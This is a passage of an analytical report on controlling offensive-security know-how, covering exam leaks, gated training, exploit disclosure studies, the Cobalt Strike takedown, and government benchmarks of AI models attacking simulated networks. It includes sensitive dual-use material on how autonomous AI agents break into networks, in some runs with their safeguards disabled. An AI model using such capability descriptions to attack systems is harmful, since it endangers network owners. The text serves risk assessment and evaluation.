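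A 2020 leak of CREST exam material shows that even old files can do damage. In August that year, documents bearing the name of NCC Group, a Manchester security company, appeared on GitHub and Dropbox. Muncaster (2021), in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal*, reports that 25 of about 400 files contained material of concern. CREST considered the material out of date but revised the course as a precaution. In a year-long investigation, it interviewed 22 people and traced the breaches to events between 2012 and 2014.

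The investigators found no sign that candidates had used the files to gain an advantage. CREST nevertheless imposed new security and process requirements on NCC Group, and NCC Group (2021) accepted them. Press accounts disagree about who leaked the files. Muncaster attributes the posting to NCC Group employees, while PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* (2021) reports that nobody established who did it.

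Attackers had little to gain from this leak either. Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data* describes one CREST exam, the CRT, as a test of basic vulnerability assessment and known security bugs. Attackers could look up those bugs without the leaked material. The leak mainly damaged confidence in the certificate, and CREST had to spend a year investigating without finding anyone who had benefited.

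Restoring an exam's secrecy after a leak is easier than restoring the value of its certificates. OffSec can replace a leaked exam machine within days, but an employer can't tell which certificate holders passed with a bought solution. OffSec can revoke a certificate if it later discovers the cheating, but by then the holder may already have done a poor job of testing a client's systems.

Leaks also threaten the seller's income. OffSec describes its confidential information as trade secrets that have commercial value because they are secret. Each pirated copy of PEN-200 could lose OffSec a sale, leaving less money for new labs and exams. The copy gives its user a convenient version of material that is mostly available elsewhere.

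Leaks do less harm when what is gated is a lawful place to practise attacks. Someone who borrows a friend's login still practises on machines that OffSec keeps separate from the internet. OffSec loses a fee and no longer knows who is practising, but nobody else's computer is at greater risk. If copies of the lab machines leaked, using them would breach OffSec's terms, but attacking them on one's own computer would not endanger anyone else's system.

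A leak of EXP-401 could help attackers more. Someone who already writes exploits could save a lot of work by learning how an expert gets past particular Windows defences. The advantage would shrink as Microsoft changed those defences, but unpatched computers might remain exposed for years. Among OffSec's courses, this is the clearest case where secrecy may protect people unconnected with the exam.

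### What an identity check shows about intent

When customers enrol, OffSec doesn't ask why they want to learn to break into computers. It gives them a questionnaire after they pay, to help tailor the course. The company reserves the right to refuse anyone, but its published procedures don't include a routine way to identify people it would distrust before they start.

Sanctions screening helps somewhat, but it can catch only people and organizations that a government has already sanctioned. The promise not to misuse the skills gives OffSec grounds to punish a customer after misuse comes to light, but dishonest applicants can easily make the promise too.

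CHECK comes closest to screening for intent. Government vetting looks for signs of possible unreliability in a person's background, and a named team leader is responsible for how the team behaves. Even so, vetting estimates how someone will act from their past conduct. It would also be hard to apply to beginners, many of whom have no employer to sponsor them and no professional record to examine.

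The identity check before an OSCP exam shows only that the person on camera has a document matching the account. This makes it harder to pay a stand-in or evade a lifetime ban, and it gives investigators a name if they need one later. The check can't show what the person plans to do. A criminal with no record can pass it with their real passport, and an intelligence officer can pass it with a genuine passport that their service issued in a false name.

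The identity check is an even weaker barrier to misuse because it happens at the exam, after the training. An adult whose account raises no sanctions problem can buy PEN-200, finish it and never take the exam, so OffSec may never see their identity document. OffSec vets its exam proctors more closely than its students, requiring prospective proctors to supply government clearance documents and undergo a background check that covers previous jobs. This makes sense if the aim is to protect the exam and its candidates, but it would be an odd way to keep attack skills from people likely to misuse them.

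### The same threats under open and gated training

Open training and gated labs and exams perform very differently against some threats and almost identically against others.

| Threat | Open training | Gated labs and exams |
|---|---|---|
| Curious novice | Offers safe targets at no cost, but can't stop the novice from trying real ones | Offers safe targets and warnings, but the fee may put the novice off |
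| Criminal | Admits anyone and relies on the difficulty of the material | Admits most people who can pay, but keeps records that may help investigators |
| State service | Provides no barrier | May block a sanctioned name, but a service can use another identity or train its own staff |
| Cheating candidate | Has little to protect when no certificate or grade is at stake | Uses identity checks, proctoring, changing tasks and revocation |
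| Unqualified tester | Can teach the missing skills, but gives clients little proof of them | Gives clients evidence of skill, and CHECK adds vetting and supervision |
| Practice on systems without permission | Removes the excuse that legal practice costs too much | Provides legal targets and monitors the labs, but can't see what students do elsewhere |

The clearest benefit of gating exams is that it hinders cheats and unqualified testers. Neither open nor gated release does much against a state service, which has its own money and skilled staff. With criminals, the main difference is that a paid provider keeps a record of its students. That record can help investigators after a crime, but only if they have some reason to connect the crime with a former student.

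Open teaching and closed exams can work together because the methods an exam tests can be taught openly as long as its tasks stay secret. Someone can learn at pwn.college, practise on Hack The Box's free machines and then pay OffSec $1,699 for the OSCP exam alone, which has no prerequisites. The free providers don't have to judge the learner's character, and an employer still gets evidence of skill. The fee is a serious obstacle for learners who chose free courses because they had no money, so an employer who wants the certificate may have to pay it.

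The two policies would conflict if open teachers published solutions to live exams, or if examiners tried to stop certificate holders from teaching general techniques. OffSec's confidentiality rule covers vulnerabilities and exploits "in the context of" its course and exam machines. A certificate holder who learned in PEN-200 how to exploit a certain kind of flaw therefore seems free to teach the technique, provided they write their own lesson and build their own target.

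## How published exploits and licensed attack tools have been used

An attacker with a published exploit or a finished attack tool has less left to do than one who has only taken a course, so the effects of publishing exploits and tools should be easier to trace in real attacks than those of teaching. Researchers have looked for exploits in attack traffic and for tools in malware. They have had more success showing that attackers use them than showing how much difference publication made.

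### Counting only what a release changes

An attacker who uses a public exploit might otherwise have written one, bought one or broken in some other way. Finding public code on a hacked server therefore doesn't show that its publication caused the break-in. The marginal effect of a release is the harm it adds minus the harm it prevents, compared with what would have happened without it:

$$M = (a \times s \times d) - (p \times h)$$

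Here $a$ is the number of added attacks, $s$ is the share of them that succeed, and $d$ is the average damage from each successful one. The variable $p$ is the number of successful attacks prevented because defenders learned or patched sooner, and $h$ is the average damage each would have done. If $M$ is positive, the release did more harm than good.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing an exploit leads to 200 extra attacks, that 5 per cent of them succeed, and that each success costs the victim $50,000. The added harm is $500,000. If publication also leads enough people to patch early that it prevents 15 equally costly break-ins, it avoids $750,000 of harm, a net reduction of $250,000.

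A release does less harm and less good when a similar exploit is already easy to find. Perhaps only a tenth of those attacks are new, and only a tenth of the prevention, since alert defenders would have patched anyway. The release still has a net benefit, but of only $25,000.

However, an exploit's earlier circulation may not reduce the harm and the benefit of publication equally, so "it's already out there" is a weak argument until someone says who has it. If criminals already trade the exploit privately and defenders have never seen it, publication might add only $50,000 of harm and still prevent $750,000. If the software's maker already has a private report and criminals know nothing, publication might add the full $500,000 and prevent only $75,000.

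Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed a fuller procedure for assessing the risks of open-weight AI models. An analyst first identifies the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without the open model. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these six steps and found six incomplete, including the treatment of cyber risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They add that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong.

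Kapoor and colleagues use the automated search for vulnerabilities as their cyber example. Attackers already had Metasploit and fuzzers (programs that feed software unusual input until something breaks), and defenders could run the same tools first. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating this work with open models, and they judged the marginal risk to be low. But they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers. Anyone applying this judgment to the far more capable models of 2026 would need to recheck those assumptions.

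Kapoor and colleagues suggest comparing an open release with a hosted one, as well as with no release, because the safeguards on hosted models can fail too. They also say their procedure isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't include weighing the benefits of release against the added risk.

Marginal reasoning can go wrong when many people use it at once. Suppose ten researchers each hold a piece of dangerous knowledge and expect one of the others to publish soon. Each can conclude that publishing adds almost nothing, even though together they give attackers everything. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) therefore argue that researchers should set aside other people's publications, including existing ones, and ask which decision they would like to see "rolled out across the whole field".

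This conflicts with the approach of Kapoor and colleagues, who treat existing publications as a main reason to call a risk small. Their approach suits one person deciding today whether to repost an exploit, since that person can't withdraw the copies already online. But a conference writing a rule for all its speakers should consider the whole field, because its rule can change what becomes available.

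### Why lessons about software flaws may not fit AI

Publication matters most to attackers who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A ready-to-run exploit extends the zone to people with hardly any skill.

They think disclosing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates distribute it easily. Someone else would probably have found the flaw anyway. These conditions often don't hold in other fields. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building with ones that had no master key. Locksmiths accused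 him of being irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argue that publishing AI research will increase misuse more often than publishing software flaws does. Much AI misuse exploits ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The victims relied on recognising a familiar voice, a usually sensible habit that no software patch can fix.

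That argument only partly applies to AI hacking. If a model finds a flaw in a program, the programmer can patch it, but the patch doesn't stop the model from finding the next flaw. Releasing such a model is therefore more like releasing a general attack tool than disclosing one vulnerability, and evidence about disclosure can't settle whether releasing the model is safe.

### Attacks before and after publication

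People had argued about full disclosure for years with little data. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) counted attacks directly using 14 honeypots, which are computers set up to attract attackers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a honeypot, so researchers don't have to separate attacks from normal traffic.

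The machines ran Windows, Linux, Solaris and OpenBSD. The researchers analysed the machines' traffic from nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They matched it against known attack patterns for 328 randomly chosen vulnerabilities. For each period, they classed each vulnerability as secret, published without a patch, or patched.

They then analysed the data in several ways, with different results. The table gives the estimated change in attacks per machine per day.

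| Analysis | Publishing without a patch | Patching a published vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of changes over time | 0.74 more | 0.48 fewer |
| Regression that allows for fixed differences between vulnerabilities | 0.11 more | 0.17 more |
| Regression that also allows for time since publication and patching | A jump, then a gradual fall | About 31 fewer |

Publication increased attacks in all three analyses, though by very different amounts, and the effect of a patch changed direction between them. The figure of 31 is hard to take literally, because published, unpatched vulnerabilities averaged only 0.45 attacks per machine per day in the raw data. Only 44 of the 328 vulnerabilities drew any attacks, so a few popular ones could strongly influence the estimates.

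A patch can increase attacks because it shows attackers where the flaw was. When a maker published a vulnerability and its patch together, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days for a vulnerability published without a patch. Arora and colleagues conclude that patches help attackers write exploits faster, but the vulnerabilities in the two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how easy they were to exploit.

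The researchers' model of an attacker helps explain why more attacks do not necessarily cause more damage. If $n$ is the share of machines with a vulnerability and $\theta$ is the share of those that owners have patched, a random attack succeeds with probability $n(1-\theta)$, which is the $s$ in the formula for the marginal effect. Publication can quickly increase the number of attackers who know about a flaw, while $\theta$ rises only as owners install the patch. Attacks may therefore become more common for a while even as each one becomes less likely to succeed.

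The honeypots also recorded attacks on unpublished vulnerabilities. The researchers found 153 cases in which a vulnerability drew attacks during an observation period. In 37 of these, the vulnerability was still unpublished, and publication was on average 253 days away. Unless the attack patterns sometimes matched the wrong flaw, some attackers knew about these vulnerabilities before publication. Secrecy therefore does not reliably keep a flaw from attackers, and it leaves users of the affected software unaware of it.

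Arora and colleagues acknowledge that they counted attempted attacks without knowing how many would have succeeded on a real machine or how much damage they would have done. Honeypots probably overstate crude attacks and miss careful ones aimed at a particular organisation. The timings are also more than twenty years old. The researchers noted in 2006 that many software makers had already started sending updates automatically, so 16 or 40 days is not a reliable guide to the time defenders have now.

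Supporters of disclosure say its main benefit is faster patching, which attack counts don't measure. Arora and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, which used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. It found that early disclosure led software makers to release patches sooner, and that makers patched vulnerabilities faster when CERT/CC had disclosed them. Makers have a financial reason to hurry, since Telang and Wattal found in another 2005 study that software companies lost market value when someone disclosed a flaw in their products.

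Faster patches prevent attacks only if people install them. Eric Rescorla found in 2003 that many users had still not taken adequate precautions weeks after information about a flaw became available. The following year, he argued that finding flaws improved software too little to justify disclosing them. This challenges the right-hand side of the formula, because disclosing a flaw prevents few attacks if the product has so many others that removing one hardly changes an attacker's chances.

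Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, later compared attacks on fully disclosed vulnerabilities with attacks on vulnerabilities disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population. It also increased the risk of a first attack after a vulnerability was reported.

According to a summary from a seminar at Temple University, Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure did not change the total volume of attacks. It moved them earlier in a vulnerability's life, which became shorter and more intense. This is compatible with the increase in attacks that Arora and colleagues found, because they compared published vulnerabilities with secret ones, while Mitra and Ransbotham compared two kinds of disclosure.

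Even if the total number of attacks stays the same, earlier attacks can do more damage because a larger share should succeed against machines whose owners haven't yet had time to patch. But a shorter period of attacks may spare owners who patch very late. For an exploit of one flaw, publication probably makes attacks happen sooner and exposes more systems to them. Neither study measured damage, and whether publication increases total damage depends on how soon a patch exists and how quickly people install it.

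### Free attack tools in criminal and state hands

A general attack tool can stay useful for years, whereas an exploit for one flaw becomes less useful as people patch it. General tools help an intruder with tasks common to almost every break-in, such as hiding code in a computer's memory or controlling the machine remotely. Many security researchers publish these tools as open-source software, which anyone can copy and change.

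Security professionals disagree about whether attack tools should be released for free. Critics, many of whom work in defence, say that free tools arm attackers and spare them the cost of developing their own (Litvak, *VB2020*, 2020). Supporters say that the tools train new researchers and let defenders test their systems against new techniques (Virus Bulletin, *VB2020 presentation & paper*, 2020). Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, noted in *The OST map* that neither side had presented much research.

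Litvak set out to map which groups used which tools. Published reports named some of the tools, but they often missed small libraries that programmers build into larger programs. Intezer says he wrote software that compiled dozens of these libraries into the forms they could take inside a finished program. He then searched Intezer's malware database for matching code. His survey covered 129 open-source tools and groups ranging from low-level gangs to state-sponsored hackers, according to Information Security Buzz (2020).

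Litvak found many connections that nobody had reported before. His map is good evidence that attackers of very different ability use free tools, but it doesn't show how many of them would have found a substitute. A state service could usually write its own tool, so free code may only save it money, unless it spends the savings on more attacks. Low-level gangs are more likely to be in the Goldilocks zone, where they would attack with a free tool but not without one.

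Trend Micro's *Red Team Tools in the Hands of Cybercriminals and Nation States* reports that malicious actors have increasingly used tools made for security testing. Any such increase could reflect a rise in attacks of all kinds rather than a shift toward these tools. Trend Micro also has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells protection against such attacks.

Shared code also helps defenders, because they can study it. In The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights*, Litvak said that attackers find it hard to disguise the compiled code of a public tool, so defenders can write detection rules for it. Intezer was able to search for programs that used MemoryModule, a free library, because its code was public. The search found many samples of the Lazarus hacking group's tools that security products had almost entirely missed.

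Those detections count as prevention in the formula, but Intezer gave examples of what it caught, not the number of attacks it stopped. They also mainly benefit organisations that use up-to-date detection. A small clinic without it gets little protection against a well-known tool, even if many researchers have studied its code.

### Cobalt Strike and its cracked copies

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program for simulating attacks that was supposed to avoid the problems of free tools. Red teams, testers who play the part of real intruders, are its main users. The program installs a component called Beacon on a target's computer. Beacon connects to the tester's server and lets the tester control the computer and install more software. Fortra acquired Cobalt Strike in 2020, according to TechTarget's *Cobalt Strike abuse drops 80% following takedown campaign*, and sells it only to buyers it has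 vetted.

That gate controls only sales. Criminals obtained older versions of Cobalt Strike, cracked them to work without a licence, and shared them on criminal marketplaces, as The HIPAA Journal reports. Both criminals and state groups used these copies to keep control of victims' systems, according to Health-ISAC's *Cobalt Strike takedown effort cuts cracked versions by 80%* (2025). They were able to use a product that professional developers had designed to imitate skilled intruders without dealing with Fortra.

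In 2021 attackers used a cracked copy of the tool against Ireland's Health Service Executive, an organisation of more than 100,000 people. By the time they demanded a ransom they had taken over more than 80 per cent of its IT system, and the organisation had to go offline. Microsoft, which describes the attack, also says that hackers used cracked copies over two years to try to infect about 1.5 million devices. These figures show how widely criminals used the tool, but not how many of the attacks depended on it, since the same people might have used something else.

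In April 2023 Fortra began legal and technical action against cracked copies of Cobalt Strike with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, an organisation through which health bodies share information about threats. The partners could not delete the copies from criminals' computers, so they targeted the servers that criminals needed to stay in contact with the computers they had infected. A court order allowed the partners to notify internet providers and computer emergency response teams, which helped to take the servers offline, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*.

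This was a new approach for Microsoft, whose earlier operations had targeted the control systems of particular malware families. The company said in *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* that it would need to be persistent, because criminals hosted cracked copies all over the world.

Police forces were working on the same problem through Operation Morpheus, which Britain's National Crime Agency led for three years with help from agencies in six other countries. It ended with a coordinated takedown in July 2024. The Record reports that the operation flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and that providers had taken down 593 of them, about 86 per cent, by March 2025. However, criminals can rent new servers at new addresses.

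Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (March 2025) reports that the number of unauthorised copies seen in the wild had fallen by 80 per cent in two years, and that "dwell time" in the United States had dropped to less than a week. Here "dwell time" probably means how long a criminal server stays online, since Fortra credits the improvement to identifying servers and notifying hosting companies faster. The term often means how long an intruder stays inside a victim's network.

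The figure of an 80 per cent fall comes from the company whose product and reputation were at stake, and it covers only the copies that somebody observed. Some criminals may have learned to hide their servers better, and others may have moved to free tools, so attacks could have fallen by much less than 80 per cent, or not at all. To estimate the marginal effect of the crackdown, someone would have to track what the criminal groups used next.

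Still, the fall is reasonable evidence that control over a tool can be partly restored after the tool has been cracked. Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike were vulnerable because their users had to keep servers on the internet, where defenders could recognise them and hosting companies could switch them off. Defenders and hosting companies can't do this to a program that runs entirely on its owner's computer, or to an open-weight AI model on private hardware.

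The licence helped too, even though it had failed to keep criminals out. Fortra had never authorised the cracked copies, so the partners could ask a court and hosting companies to act against any server that ran one. Someone who publishes a free tool allows everyone to run it, so to get a server taken down, the author or the police would usually have to show what its operator was doing with the tool.

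However, reducing the unauthorised use of a single product took three organisations and police from seven countries, and they have to keep working because the cracked versions still exist. A vendor that expects to rely on takedowns should treat that work as part of selling the tool.

### Why teaching is harder to measure

The studies of exploits and tools do not measure the effects of teaching. Arora and colleagues could recognise an exploit by its traffic, and Litvak a tool by its code, but a person who learned a technique at pwn.college and writes a new exploit leaves nothing that points to the course. The evidence on courses is mostly enrolment figures and isolated reports, such as Schneier's on the class at Sonoma State University.

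Teaching also changes what people can do with other public material. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, it raises their capacity to absorb and apply knowledge. After a course, a beginner may be able to adapt a published exploit for the first time, and a system administrator may understand why a patch is urgent. Training can therefore help both attackers and defenders, and its effect depends partly on which exploits and tools are available when the student finishes.

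A gated provider such as OffSec knows its customers' names, so it could at least begin to investigate misuse by comparing them with the names of people convicted of computer crimes. The comparison would miss every attacker the police never caught, and it wouldn't show whether the course had made the crime possible.

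## What an AI model adds to published instruction

Elias Levy's 1996 tutorial explained buffer overflows clearly, but a reader who wanted to break into a computer still had months of work ahead. They had to learn C and assembly language, find a program with that flaw, and keep testing until the program did what they wanted instead of crashing. A reader who persisted learned a skill they could use on other programs without the tutorial.

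Someone who gives the same program to a good enough AI model may get a working exploit without learning any of this. They have a usable capability, meaning they can do the job today with the help they have.

A person who can't write an exploit often can't tell why one failed, or whether the model's report of success is true. Novices therefore need a reliable model much more than experts do, because an expert can fix a half-finished exploit.

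### "It is all on the internet already"

Opponents of restrictions on AI models often argue that attackers can already find the same information online, which is largely true of attack methods. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, planned to say in November 2026 that AI had not invented new ways to attack. He expected more incidents because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities "at a scale that was once unimaginable".

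But the main shortage was always of people with the skill to apply the methods, and of those people's time. Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* describes an April 2026 letter in which British ministers warned businesses of a shift from attacks by a small pool of highly skilled criminals to tools that can replicate what those criminals do. Like a ready-to-run exploit, such a tool widens Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone to include people who could not have applied the published knowledge themselves.

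In some cases, a model still adds little to published material. A model that only explains how a buffer overflow works offers little beyond a good free course, except that students can ask it as many questions as they like. An attacker who wants to exploit an old flaw that Metasploit already covers doesn't need a model to write the exploit. How much a new model helps an attacker therefore depends on whether that attacker already has a textbook, a finished exploit or another model of similar skill.

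### From capture-the-flag tasks to working exploits

Capture-the-flag tasks, which pwn.college uses to teach people, are also a common test for models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its tasks by how much experience a person would usually need to complete them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives one to three years for an "apprentice" task and at least ten for an "expert" one. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, succeeded on expert tasks 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

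AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a later version of Mythos Preview solved all six tasks estimated at eight hours or more, and did so on every attempt. These estimates are approximate because AISI had timed people on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. More importantly, a test can't rank models that solve all its hardest tasks.

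In capture-the-flag tasks, the solver also knows that somebody put a solvable flaw there, a hint that real software doesn't provide. Exploit benchmarks use real flaws, but most of them measure only whether a model can turn a flaw that someone has already found into an attack.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each task, the model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to run unauthorised code and read a protected flag. A second AI system checks that the model used the intended flaw rather than an easier way in. With standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (about 17 per cent) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 (about 13 per cent). Turning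 the defences on cut the success rates substantially, though not to zero.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) left V8's defences on and recorded partial progress across 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code, through crashing the program and controlling its memory, to running any code the attacker chooses. For each of 41 flaws, each model got 300 turns and the patch that fixed the flaw. Mythos Preview reached the final step on 18 flaws. Of eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 reached it, on one flaw, and only when it ran in OpenAI's own command-line program.

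Mythos Preview did better on V8 in ExploitBench, even with the defences on, than in ExploitGym, where it solved 38 of 185 V8 tasks with them off. The two benchmarks used different flaws and limits, and ExploitGym by default leaves out the patch, which would show exactly which lines were wrong. A success rate from one benchmark therefore can't be applied to the other.

ExploitBench also provides good evidence against the argument that "it is all on the internet already". Every model received the same source code, patch and tools, so the gap between one success and 18 must come mostly from the models' ability to use them. The work isn't trivial for human experts either, since Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for each of these flaws, even after the patch is out.

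By July 2026 the most capable models reached the final step on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly scored 100 per cent in September, up from 78.5 per cent for its predecessor. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32 per cent without reaching the final step once, because percentage scores on this benchmark include credit for partial progress.

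Finding an unknown flaw in a real product is a harder test. The security company Irregular tests for this with its FrontierCyber tasks, which use real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the Easy tasks, 30 per cent of the Medium ones and 39 per cent of the Hard ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 14, 15 and 17 per cent. Neither model solved any tasks in the top category, Elite. Both did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a task is for a model.

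### Attacks on simulated networks

A real intruder has to combine many steps, and an early mistake can make later ones impossible. AISI tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attacker must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the kinds of work involved, including scouting the network, stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse engineering. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the range.

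Cooling Tower, another range, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

| Range | Results published | Model | Complete successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
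| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Later version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Later version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | AISI |
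| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | Mathur |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Mathur |

A low success rate can still be useful to an attacker who can try again. If each run succeeds with probability $q$, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

A model that succeeds in three runs out of ten has about a 66 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three runs. One that succeeds in one run out of ten has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Against a real company the runs wouldn't be independent, since a failed attempt might alert the defenders or crash a machine. The Last Ones has no active defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route to the goal. AISI therefore concluded in April only that Mythos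 Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

Zero Energy removes some of these limitations. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a fictional research company with separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its computers. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps and did not plant an attack route in it. The models had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research network's main administrator account without instructions from AISI. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

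AISI had made a configuration mistake, though, that let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The models still started without login details. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards and turned off some of Windows' built-in protection, which didn't work well in the simulation. The network had no real users or cloud services, and nobody was watching it or responding to the attack.

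According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, Help Net Security reports. That seems fair, because many real companies have weaker settings than Zero Energy and nobody watching at night, so the test's lack of defenders matters less for them than for a bank.

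### Novices with and without AI

A model's score when it works alone doesn't show how much it helps a beginner. The beginner may ask for the wrong thing, give up early or believe a false answer. To measure that help, researchers have to randomly assign similar people to work with or without AI and compare their results.

AISI commissioned such a trial from RAND, an American research organisation. The researchers wanted to know how much AI helps attackers below expert level. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes 157 participants who attempted tasks between September 2025 and January 2026. The tasks covered network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. About half of the participants had AI tools.

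*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports no statistically significant benefit from AI. Even with AI, participants generally struggled, and they almost never succeeded at the more difficult challenges.

AI may have helped even if a trial's result is statistically insignificant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person attempts one task and 20 per cent succeed without AI. A trial with 78 people in each group would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 40 per cent, but it would usually miss a rise to 30 per cent. RAND's trial had a different sensitivity because its participants attempted several tasks, but it could also have missed a smaller benefit. Its result is decent evidence against a dramatic benefit from the tools of late 2025.

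Sperisen and colleagues then compared humans with AI agents, which are models that can run commands, look at the results and continue without a person approving each step. They concluded in June 2026 that the models available that April had made offensive capabilities much more accessible than 2025 models had, even to people without special expertise. This is plausible, because an agent that can finish a task needs less help from its user. But comparing agents with people doesn't measure how much agents help novices, who still have to set the agent up, get past any safeguards, choose a target and recognise when the agent has gone wrong. AISI didn't measure help to human attackers in the Zero Energy tests either.

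Other studies of beginners offer weaker evidence. Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day competition. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained a lot while less-skilled teams did worse. The teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so the less-skilled teams that used it may have already differed from those that didn't. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) found that an AI framework gave a newcomer to capture-the-flag competitions useful structure, but it followed only one person, who was already a skilled IT professional. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) found that people improved at a defensive task, detecting intrusions, when they worked with a model.

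No sound controlled study has measured how much the AI agents of late 2026 help novice attackers. The only sizeable randomised trial used older tools, and models have improved so much since then that its result is a poor guide to the present.

### Training labs and certificates

Models could solve beginners' exercises well before they could attack a network. In *Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Bakker and Hastings (2025) tested OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o on Bandit, a free training game in which players use Linux commands to find the password for the next level. The model solved 18 of the 25 levels that worked with their set-up, and two more after small hints. By February 2026, every leading model had fully solved AISI's basic tasks, according to The Decoder.

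*Skill or Shortcut*, a study by Carnegie Mellon University's security institute, CyLab, examines six years of logs from the institute's training competitions. It reports that solving patterns began to change in 2023, and that challenges which used to take a long time were being solved faster through 2025 and into 2026. AI is an obvious explanation, but the logs alone are not enough to rule out better-prepared players or shared solutions.

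A flag proves that a person or a model solved the challenge. When only people could solve challenges, sites could treat a long list of flags as a rough record of personal skill. Now that models can solve them too, an employer who sees such a list has to ask how the applicant got it. Similarly, a student who lets a model do the exercises can finish a course without the practice that made it worth taking.

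Proctored exams are in a better position, but models weaken one of their defences. OffSec can make a leaked OSCP solution useless by changing the exam machine, but that won't stop a candidate who secretly uses a model capable of attacking machines it has never seen. To stop that candidate, OffSec must rely on its chatbot ban and the proctor's checks.

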